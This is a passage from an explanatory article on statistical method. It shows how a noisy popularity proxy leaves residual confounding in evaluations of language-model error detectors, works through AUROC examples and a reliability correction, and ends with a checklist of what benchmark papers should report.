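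Grading refusals as correct can hide an effect of frequency. An AI grader in Brzezinka's study marked about 88% of Gemma-4's refusals as correct. The model refused mostly when it was unfamiliar with the entity, so its accuracy looked flat across the popularity range. On the questions it answered, accuracy rose from zero for the least-viewed tenth of entities to 25% for the most-viewed tenth.

### How a weak proxy leaves the confound in place

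All these adjustments need a measure of frequency, and usually the researcher has only a proxy. Return to the detector that responds only to popularity, which scored 0.80 on the whole test and 0.50 within each true group. Suppose the proxy puts 20% of each group in the wrong one, regardless of whether the model's answers were right. The apparently popular group then contains:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
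|---|---|---|
| Truly popular (detector's score is 1) | 320 | 80 |
| Truly obscure (detector's score is 0) | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 340 | 160 |

The detector gives a score of 1 to 320 of the 340 right answers (94%) and 80 of the 160 wrong ones (50%). Its AUROC within this group is

0.5 + (0.94 − 0.50)/2 = 0.72

In the apparently obscure group, it gives a score of 1 to 80 of the 160 right answers (50%) and 20 of the 340 wrong ones (6%), and the AUROC is again

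0.5 + (0.50 − 0.06)/2 = 0.72

A researcher who saw 0.72 in both groups would probably conclude that the detector works at every level of popularity, although it contains no information about truth. The result improves slowly as the proxy gets better:

| Share of entities in the wrong group | AUROC within each apparent group |
|---|---|
| 50% (labels are random) | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
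| 5% | 0.58 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

Even with 95% of the labels right, the detector keeps about a quarter of its original advantage over guessing.

The other tools do no better with the same labels. Matching right and wrong answers on the proxy gives 0.72 again. Controlling for the proxy lowers the detector's correlation with correctness only from 0.60 to 0.51. The detector is just a more accurate measure of popularity than the proxy is, but its original 0.80 appears to beat popularity by a wide margin because a baseline that uses the proxy alone scores 0.68.

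Statisticians call the confounding that remains after adjustment residual confounding. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths over 120 summer days. The two correlated at 0.49, entirely because of hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the link remained statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

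Adjusting for several good proxies can still leave a false result. *An Investigation of the Significance of Residual Confounding Effect* reports another simulation, which adjusted for every confound but recorded a few cases of each one wrongly. A factor with no effect on the outcome still appeared significant in 77% of 500 runs.

More data makes false positives more likely, because even a small leftover link is easier to detect in a large sample. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's comparisons, the predictor and the confound each had a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 20% of the variation in each measure was noise. With 3,000 observations, 16% of tests gave a false positive, instead of the intended 5%. When reliability was 0.4, 48% did. This adds to the doubt about Brzezinka's evidence that a probe predicts errors beyond what page views predict.

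If only the control is noisy, a weak proxy is still better than none, because a better control always leaves less of the confound. Westfall and Yarkoni found that a moderately reliable control could produce more false positives than a very poor one, but Zoh and colleagues show that this happens only because the original calculation gave the predictor and the control the same reliability.

A researcher who knows the proxy's reliability can correct for it. If the proxy's errors are random, Zoh and colleagues' equations imply that the part of a correlation that frequency doesn't explain is

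*r*(*d*,*c*) − *r*(*d*,*p*) × *r*(*c*,*p*) / *R*

where *d* is the detector's score, *c* is correctness, *p* is the proxy and *R* is its reliability. In the example, the proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with true popularity, so *R* is 0.36, and the formula gives

0.60 − 0.60 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0

which is the right answer. Treating the proxy as perfect (*R* = 1) would give 0.38, and guessing that *R* is 0.5 would give 0.17. A researcher could estimate *R* by comparing the proxy with real counts from an open corpus, using entities from the same range of popularity as the test. If that isn't possible, the researcher can at least report how reliable the proxy would have to be for the result to survive.

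Spisak's second question is less vulnerable to this problem. If a probe's scores are unrelated to true frequency among equally correct answers, random errors in the proxy won't create a link, though they can hide a real one. The confounding is still obvious in the example, where the detector gives a score of 1 to 94% of right answers about apparently popular entities and to 50% of right answers about apparently obscure ones.

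### What a paper should report

Frequency is one of many things that can make a test measure something other than what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that the accuracy score from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked the models more as reasoning tests did than as other bias tests did. This kind of comparison can't identify a frequency confound, because frequency varies between questions and all the models answer the same ones. Finding one requires results for each question, which Desai and colleagues have released for their tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such results should be released for every evaluation.

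Current practice falls well short of that. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their checklist asks whether a model's failures are related to something the test isn't meant to measure. For frequency, a paper could answer that question by reporting:

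- The role that frequency plays in the research question, and why.
- The source of the frequency figures, the period they cover, and how well they match real counts within the range of entities tested.
- The main result with and without adjustment.
- The result in each frequency band, with a margin of error and the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.
- The score of a frequency-only baseline on the same items.
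- How the rare and frequent items differ in token count, language, date and kind of fact.
- The items themselves, with each one's frequency figure and the model's response.
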